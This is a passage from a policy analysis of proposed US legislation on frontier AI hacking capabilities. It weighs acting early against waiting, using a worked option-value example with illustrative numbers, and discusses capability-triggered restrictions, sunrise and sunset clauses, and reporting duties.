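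The immediate override of state laws also creates a gap. If it applies to existing laws, developers could stop sending incident reports to California and New York on 1 March 2027, almost six months before Commerce has to be ready to receive them. Large developers could also take down the frameworks that California requires, a year before they have a federal duty to publish one. During that year, the public would have less information than it has now, even though the bill is meant to strengthen oversight. Congress could avoid this by displacing each state duty only when the matching federal duty takes effect. Trahan's floor might have the same flaw, depending on how it treats a federal duty that has been enacted but hasn't taken effect.

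Several of the other delays are also unnecessary. California has required the largest developers to publish frameworks since January 2026, so Congress could give them 60 days to file those with Commerce and let them improve the frameworks later. It could also let Commerce issue its first rules with immediate effect and take comments afterward. Commerce did something similar in November 2026, when it issued an interim export rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centers abroad. If no verifier had a license by a fixed date, CAISI could do the first assessments itself, which would give Commerce a reason to hurry and mean that companies would gain nothing from a slow start.

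## Whether Congress should act before a capability is widely available

Congress has probably missed its chance to act before hacking skills like Claude Mythos Preview's became widely available. OpenAI has sold GPT-5.5, a comparable model, to the public since April 2026, and even a law passed very quickly wouldn't make developers publish safety frameworks until 2028. A law passed in 2027 will mostly matter for skills that models haven't yet shown, such as reliably breaking into well-defended networks. AISI couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against one. If a model that can do so reliably appears in 2028, Congress will have had to decide in 2027 whether to have rules ready for it.

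### The argument for acting early

The case for early legislation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some tools work only through the developer, such as testing a model before release, refusing dangerous requests and switching the model off.
2. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them.
3. A new law usually takes longer to bind companies than a new skill takes to spread.
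4. So if Congress wants to use those tools on a new skill, it has to put them into law before the skill spreads.

Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* came close to making this argument in spring 2026. It objected that the public had to rely on Anthropic's goodwill, when another company might have released the model broadly or published its weights.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is only about when Congress should act if it wants these tools, not whether their benefits outweigh their drawbacks.

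The first premise is true, but several other tools keep working after the developer has lost control.

| Tool | Only the developer and vetted partners have the model | The public can use a guarded service | Anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing | Can lead to a delay or better safeguards | Can still lead to better safeguards | Tells defenders what to expect |
| Emergency order | Stops the model | Stops the model, but attackers keep any code they have | Stops the developer's downloads and perhaps large hosts, but not existing copies |
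| Early access for defenders | Gives them a head start | Gives little head start | Gives no head start |
| Finding and patching flaws | Works | Works | Works, and is most urgent |
| Criminal law | Works against insiders and partners | Works, with the developer's logs as evidence | Works, but the attacker is harder to trace |

CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from July 2026, concentrates on measures that don't depend on the developer. It recommends that Congress require, or at least strongly encourage, a thorough check of government and civilian networks. Congress would also pay for repairs by those who can't easily afford them, including open-source programmers, small businesses and local utilities. CISA would design a system for tracking breaches, so that one victim's experience could help others block the same attack.

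These measures take time, though. CSIS says AI-enabled defenses have done best in pilots and controlled settings, and it expects a period of severe vulnerability before organizations have fully deployed them. The tools that work through the developer can provide some of that time, but delaying a release does little good if nobody patches vulnerable software in the meantime.

The second premise is true of copies that people have already downloaded, but an American law can't stop a foreign company from publishing weights. Just Security's example of an open release comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that an American review would not have bound. Just Security proposes controlling the supply of advanced chips, but accepts that this would only buy time. The second premise therefore supports early rules mainly for American developers that might publish their weights or lose them to a thief.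 If a developer keeps the weights on its own servers, officials can still act after release, as they did with Fable 5.

The third premise holds for duties that need new regulations. The 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents has taken nearly five years to bind anyone, while open models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months. The premise doesn't hold for an emergency power that takes effect the day the president signs the bill, because a frightened Congress could pass such a bill quickly.

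But if Congress granted a new power in a crisis, the government would still need people who know how to use it. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) argues that AI could pose very serious national security risks within ten years, and possibly within two. He says that only the federal government has the resources to manage these risks, and that it should start building the necessary expertise now because doing so takes more than a few months.

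This is a good argument for hiring, but Congress could pay for more testers at CAISI without regulating anyone. Bullock replies that a statute would give a later administration legal powers it could use when it became more worried, even if the current one did little with them. Staff would also learn more from handling real incident reports than from preparing for hypothetical ones.

### What officials do without rules

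The government may still intervene against developers without a statute. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) warns that officials who meet a new danger unprepared may have to choose between cracking down and accepting the danger. Its main example is June 2026, when the administration set up a voluntary review and less than two weeks later forced two Anthropic models offline.

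They also warn of "governance by streetlight", in which officials act on the dangers they happen to hear about and miss the ones that companies hide. A developer that finds an alarming capability in its next model might hesitate to tell a government that could shut the product down. If so, improvised crackdowns make officials less likely to hear about the next danger.

One could answer that improvised controls are easy to undo. Commerce dropped the Fable 5 controls after 18 days, while a statute with the same faults might last for decades. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, argued in Hyperdimensional's *New Sages Unrivalled* that Americans are often at their best when improvising. But he also expected Mythos-level skills to cause some significant security crises as they spread.

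Some effects of the June order may outlast it, however. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) points out that foreign governments learned that Washington can cut off their access to American models at will. Some of those governments may now prefer Chinese models.

A new law would prevent this kind of improvisation only if it also limited the older powers. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* predicts that an administration with unchecked export controls would ignore a new framework. The risk of crackdowns is therefore mostly a reason to pass rules that bind officials. People who want little regulation have reason to support such rules. Leicht and Phillips-Robins urge libertarians to develop narrow options now, before a crisis makes their usual position politically impossible.

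Even so, the two authors would start with voluntary reviews by CAISI and with better tests for open models. In July, they thought that Congress was unlikely to pass a major AI bill in 2026 and that waiting for one would waste months.

### Early access for defenders as a legal duty

Anthropic voluntarily gave defenders access to Mythos Preview first, through Project Glasswing. *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*, from the biological risk group SecureBio, calls this "an ad hoc success". In *The Washington Times* (2026), Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI proposed that Congress make Project Glasswing's approach a legal requirement. Developers would have to notify the government before deploying a frontier model and give vetted defenders access to it. Parikh also supports Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, and offers his proposal as a narrower alternative.

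Congress could write this duty early more easily than a ban or a licensing system, because someone would only have to find that a model was clearly better at hacking than those already available, not that it was too dangerous to release.

Choosing which defenders get access is harder. American Action Forum's *The Mythos Breakthrough* reports the complaint that Glasswing protected a small group of mostly American firms and left everyone else exposed. A statute could reserve access for hospitals, utilities and open-source programmers. But each new partner adds accounts that an intruder might steal, and reports of unauthorized access to Mythos emerged within weeks of its announcement.

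Someone also has to pay for defenders' access. At Glasswing's prices, 100 million tokens of output cost $12,500, which is negligible for Microsoft but not for a small water utility. Serving many defenders also takes computing power that the developer could sell to other customers. According to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, White House officials cited a shortage of computing power when they reportedly held up access to Mythos for more firms.

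Access alone also doesn't fix the flaws that models find. In April, Ball wrote that most of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unfixed, and the Stimson Center says the people who patch software often can't keep up with the reports they already get. Congress should therefore fund repairs along with access, because otherwise access could mainly produce a longer list of known flaws.

The duty would be most useful before an American company published a model's weights, because defenders would get their head start before anyone could copy the model. It wouldn't bind Chinese developers, but it could still help defend against their models, because an American closed model will usually have the same capability several months earlier.

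### The case for waiting

The legal scholars Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that lawmakers are far more likely to do harm by rushing than by waiting too long. They say that nobody yet knows enough about AI to write good rules, and that bad rules are "sticky" because companies reorganize around a statute and the people who benefit from it defend it.

They cite a California furniture flammability rule that in effect became a national standard. Manufacturers responded by using potentially toxic flame retardants, and the harm to health became clear only later. They also cite federal environmental reviews, which can cost $250,000 to $2 million each, though the government has little information about whether the benefits justify the cost.

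Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, makes the economic version of this argument in The Dispatch's *Is AI Moving Too Fast or Is Regulation?* He argues that a regulator who waits can still act later, with better information, and that this option has value. The R Street Institute cites the early internet as a precedent, because Congress let it grow without first trying to solve every hypothetical problem.

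These arguments are serious, but they are harder to defend for dangerous cyber capabilities. Rinehart wrote in early 2025 about state bills in Texas and Virginia that mainly concerned discrimination by AI systems, a harm that courts and regulators can often correct as cases come in. Dickinson and Frazier likewise want the courts to handle most AI harms under existing law, because judges can adapt general standards such as "reasonable care" to new facts. But courts can do little for a cyberattack victim who can't trace the attacker, or whose losses exceed everything the developer owns.

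Dickinson and Frazier also wrote a little over six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Leicht and Phillips-Robins now cite Frazier and Ball as favoring voluntary reviews by CAISI. Such reviews are still far from a legal duty, but Frazier, one of the main advocates of patience, now appears to support some preparation.

Waiting doesn't always produce knowledge. Center for AI Policy's *The Cost of Congressional Inaction on AI Legislation* describes how the Congress of 2023 and 2024 convened experts and held hearings, but ended with little more than recommendations. The American Action Forum suggests working groups from different industries as the next step, which could easily end the same way. A Lawfare article defending state AI laws offers a useful test for people who say a better law should come from Congress. They should be able to describe that law and have some reason to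 think Congress will pass it.

The objection about thresholds is stronger. Dickinson and Frazier expect that many more models than lawmakers intended will soon exceed a threshold based on computing power. Since smaller models can also become dangerous, a fixed threshold could cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. This is a good reason not to rely permanently on a threshold of 10^26 operations, but it doesn't count against a law based on a model's measured hacking skill. SecureBio thinks experts have a clearer idea of what counts as dangerous in hacking than in biology, where the harm depends on physical work in a laboratory.

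Ball accepts that no regulation will keep these skills from hostile actors, and expects such actors to match Mythos Preview within a year or two. The Stimson Center agrees that limits on access help only briefly. But Ball argues that because the skills will spread, everyone needs to know early what the best models can do, so he supports California's disclosure law. The objection therefore applies to a law meant to keep a skill secret for good, but not to one meant to help people prepare.

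The Trump administration's main worry about detailed rules is that they would slow American companies in their competition with China. CSIS says nobody has substantiated this view and that even large technology companies don't all share it. The risk depends heavily on the type of rule. Reporting an incident takes some staff time, while an approval process with no deadline could keep a model off the market until rivals overtook it. Leicht and Phillips-Robins, who want more preparation, also warn that strict licensing could damage the industry.

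The Stimson Center's most distinctive argument is that letting only approved organizations use the best models gives a few companies and agencies the power to decide who can defend themselves. It argues that open models let a hospital in a poor country adapt a tool cheaply and run it on its own machines, and let outsiders look for faults. The Center also thinks that restricting access diverts money from stronger defenses.

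The point about money is weak because the proposed cut to CISA would hurt defense much more than the cost of testing models would. The draft bill to fund CAISI would authorize $100 million a year, while the Stimson Center itself reports that the administration proposed cutting CISA by $700 million for 2027.

The point about power is stronger. But open access also helps attackers, who may need only one unpatched machine. The Stimson Center also accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, as the first model of its kind, so the disagreement is mostly about how long restrictions should last and who decides when they end.

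### Collingridge's dilemma and choices that are hard to undo

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a new technology is easy to change, but people can't yet foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Supporters of early AI laws worry that Congress will act too late to change the technology easily, while supporters of waiting worry that it will act before it can foresee the effects.

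Collingridge recommended making decisions whose mistakes can be discovered quickly and undone easily. Publishing a model's weights fails this test because it can't be undone. A permanent statute does badly too, because it is hard to repeal. Old statutes can also have effects that nobody imagined when Congress passed them. In 2023 officials regulated AI models under a law from 1950, and in 2026 they did so under a law from 2018.

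Economists have a way to put a price on keeping a choice open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed it for decisions about nature. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later restated the simplest version. The owner of a piece of land can develop it now or preserve it. Development is permanent, but an owner who preserves the land can still develop it next period, after learning which use is worth more. If P and D are the future benefits of preservation and development, the value of being able to choose after learning is

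E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

where E means the average over everything that might happen. The first part is what the owner can expect by learning first and then choosing. The second part is what the owner can expect by choosing now, using only averages. The difference is never negative, because someone who knows more can always do at least as well as someone who has to guess.

Both sides of the AI debate can use this result. Rinehart thinks Congress should wait because regulation is the irreversible step. Supporters of early action say the same of releasing a model's weights, so they want Congress to stop the release until people know more. The OECD notes in its discussion of cost-benefit analysis that both the costs of a policy and the benefits it protects can be irreversible.

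This example uses invented numbers. An American developer has a model with a new hacking skill and plans to publish the weights. There is a 20% chance the skill is dangerous. If it is, and no law stops publication, attackers will do $100 billion in damage next year. A law against publication would prevent $60 billion of that, and the rest would come from other models. The law would cost society $5 billion this year and a total of $15 billion over all later years, mostly in lost benefits. In a year everyone will learn whether the skill is dangerous, and Congress can then pass or repeal the law.

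If the developer won't publish before next year, waiting is better. There is a 20% chance that Congress will then have to pass the law, in which case society would bear $15 billion in costs and $40 billion in damage. The expected total is $11 billion (20% of $55 billion). Acting now leads to the same $11 billion next year, plus $5 billion this year. Without new information, Congress's best option next year would be to pass no law, with expected damage of $20 billion, so the chance to learn is worth $9 billion ($20 billion minus $11 billion).

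But if the developer would publish this year, a law passed next year comes too late. In that case, waiting costs $20 billion (20% of $100 billion), while acting now still costs $16 billion.

| Assumption | Expected cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer won't publish before next year | $16 billion | $11 billion | Wait |
| The developer would publish this year | $16 billion | $20 billion | Act now |
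| The developer would publish this year, and Congress could never repeal the law | $28 billion | $20 billion | Wait |
| The developer would publish this year, but foreign models mean the law prevents only $20 billion in damage | $24 billion | $20 billion | Wait |
| The developer won't publish before next year, but Congress learns about the danger only if it acts now | $16 billion | $20 billion | Act now |

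The assumed publication date is the first assumption to change the answer, but the other rows matter too. If the developer would publish this year and Congress can repeal the law, acting now is better than waiting when the chance of danger is above about 11%. If Congress could never repeal the law, the threshold would be 33%. So someone who wants early action should also want a law that is easy to repeal.

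Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assume information arrives with time whatever the decision-maker does. The last row drops this assumption, which is doubtful for AI because much of the important information is inside the companies. OpenAI's staff, for example, saw warning signs weeks before the public heard of the attack on Hugging Face. State disclosure laws help somewhat, but Bullock says that xAI complies with California's by publishing a very general description of how it manages risk. If officials would learn much more with a federal reporting law, waiting is less valuable than Rinehart's argument suggests.

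The best time to act also depends on how fast people learn. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives a climate example in which waiting can be best when people learn fast and the climate changes slowly. Slow learning combined with a risk of sudden damage favors early action.

Testers can measure a model's hacking skill in weeks, which is faster than the skill usually spreads. They take much longer to learn what effects it has in the world. For example, people still don't know how much of October's surge in software flaws was due to AI. A law triggered by test results could therefore still take effect in time, but one that required proof of harm probably couldn't.

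### Rules that can change

Congress could pass restrictions now that take effect only once a model shows a particular skill in testing. For example, developers might have to limit a model to vetted users once it took over a well-defended simulated network in three of ten attempts. Just Security proposes a similar rule, under which regulators could pause a release when a model crossed a threshold set in advance by law, but couldn't interfere with training or testing. That rule would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which came from a model in internal testing, so a trigger should also start reporting and security duties inside the company.

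*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives this kind of rule some theoretical support. In its model, there are two ways to learn about a technology. A developer can scale it up and observe the results, which is risky if nobody can reverse the step, or everyone can wait, which delays the benefits. The developer knows at least as much as the regulator, but cares less about the harm to others or gains more from success.

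The best rule in their model is an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the developer may go by each date. The regulator sets the cap based on what it has learned so far and imposes no other penalty. This gives society the best guaranteed result even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer has learned or how much it likes risk. A developer that goes slower than the cap probably has bad news about the technology, and its caution helps everyone. Of the rules with this guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would always still want to follow later.

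The paper doesn't say where the cap should be or how to enforce it. Its model has only one developer and no foreign rival that could ignore the rule. The two economists say that the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments now looks premature, because continued scaling has taught people a lot without causing significant harm. Their theory supports a limit that is adjusted as evidence comes in, rather than a general pause.

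*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same economists, compares a related rule to a regulatory sandbox, a program in which companies test a new product under supervision. The Regulatory Review's *How Congress Can Rescue AI Innovation from a 50-State Maze* (2025) recommends sandboxes as a form of trial and error. But a sandbox usually relaxes existing rules, and frontier models face hardly any federal safety rules. A sandbox would suit a limited release to defenders better than the publication of weights, because nobody can recall weights once they are published.

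A restriction triggered by a capability also needs a way to end, because restricting an American service achieves less once open models have the same capability. But if the restriction ended automatically, one careless foreign release could remove it. The words "not publicly available" in the FRONTIER Act might have the same effect. It would be safer to have CAISI review the restriction once open models catch up and explain whether it still helps.

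Dickinson and Frazier propose a sunrise clause, under which a law takes effect only once the agency can enforce it. This would avoid requiring paperwork before anyone at the agency is qualified to review it. But an administration that disliked the law could keep it from taking effect by leaving the agency understaffed. Congress could prevent this by setting a final date on which the duties begin even if the agency isn't ready.

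They also recommend a sunset clause, under which a law expires unless Congress renews it. In the illustrative example, being able to remove a harmless law cuts the cost of acting early from $28 billion to $16 billion. But Congress might let a law lapse while it is still useful, as it did for several weeks with most of the Defense Production Act. A developer could publish a model's weights during a gap that long.

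The expiry date also has to leave time to gather evidence. If the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 March 2027 and expired after three years, Congress would have about a year of verifiers' reports before deciding whether to renew it. If Commerce was as late as CISA has been with its reporting rule, the act could expire before the first report arrived. The period should therefore start when the main duties take effect, and the law should require a review of whether it has reduced harm.

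Congress could let an agency adjust the law's thresholds without a new vote. Washington Examiner's *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress’s court* suggests that Congress write lasting principles and let NIST update the tests, since legislators can't revise technical rules quickly enough. The law would have to state this power clearly because, as Bullock warns, courts have become skeptical of agencies that read their powers broadly. Congress could also limit how far the agency can move the thresholds, so that it couldn't gradually extend the law to every small developer.

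The most cautious option is to require reports first and add restrictions later. In the example, suppose a law that only required reports cost $1 billion and let Congress learn whether the skill was dangerous. If the developer won't publish before next year, the expected total cost is $12 billion, compared with $16 billion for restricting immediately and $20 billion for waiting without learning anything. If the developer would publish this year, reporting wouldn't prevent publication, and the total is $21 billion, more than restricting immediately or waiting.

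A law that only requires reports relies on no American developer publishing a dangerous model before Congress acts again, which looks risky given how long Congress took over the first bills. Congress could reduce the risk by adding a short-term emergency power, subject to quick review by a judge, which would place little burden on developers until somebody used it.
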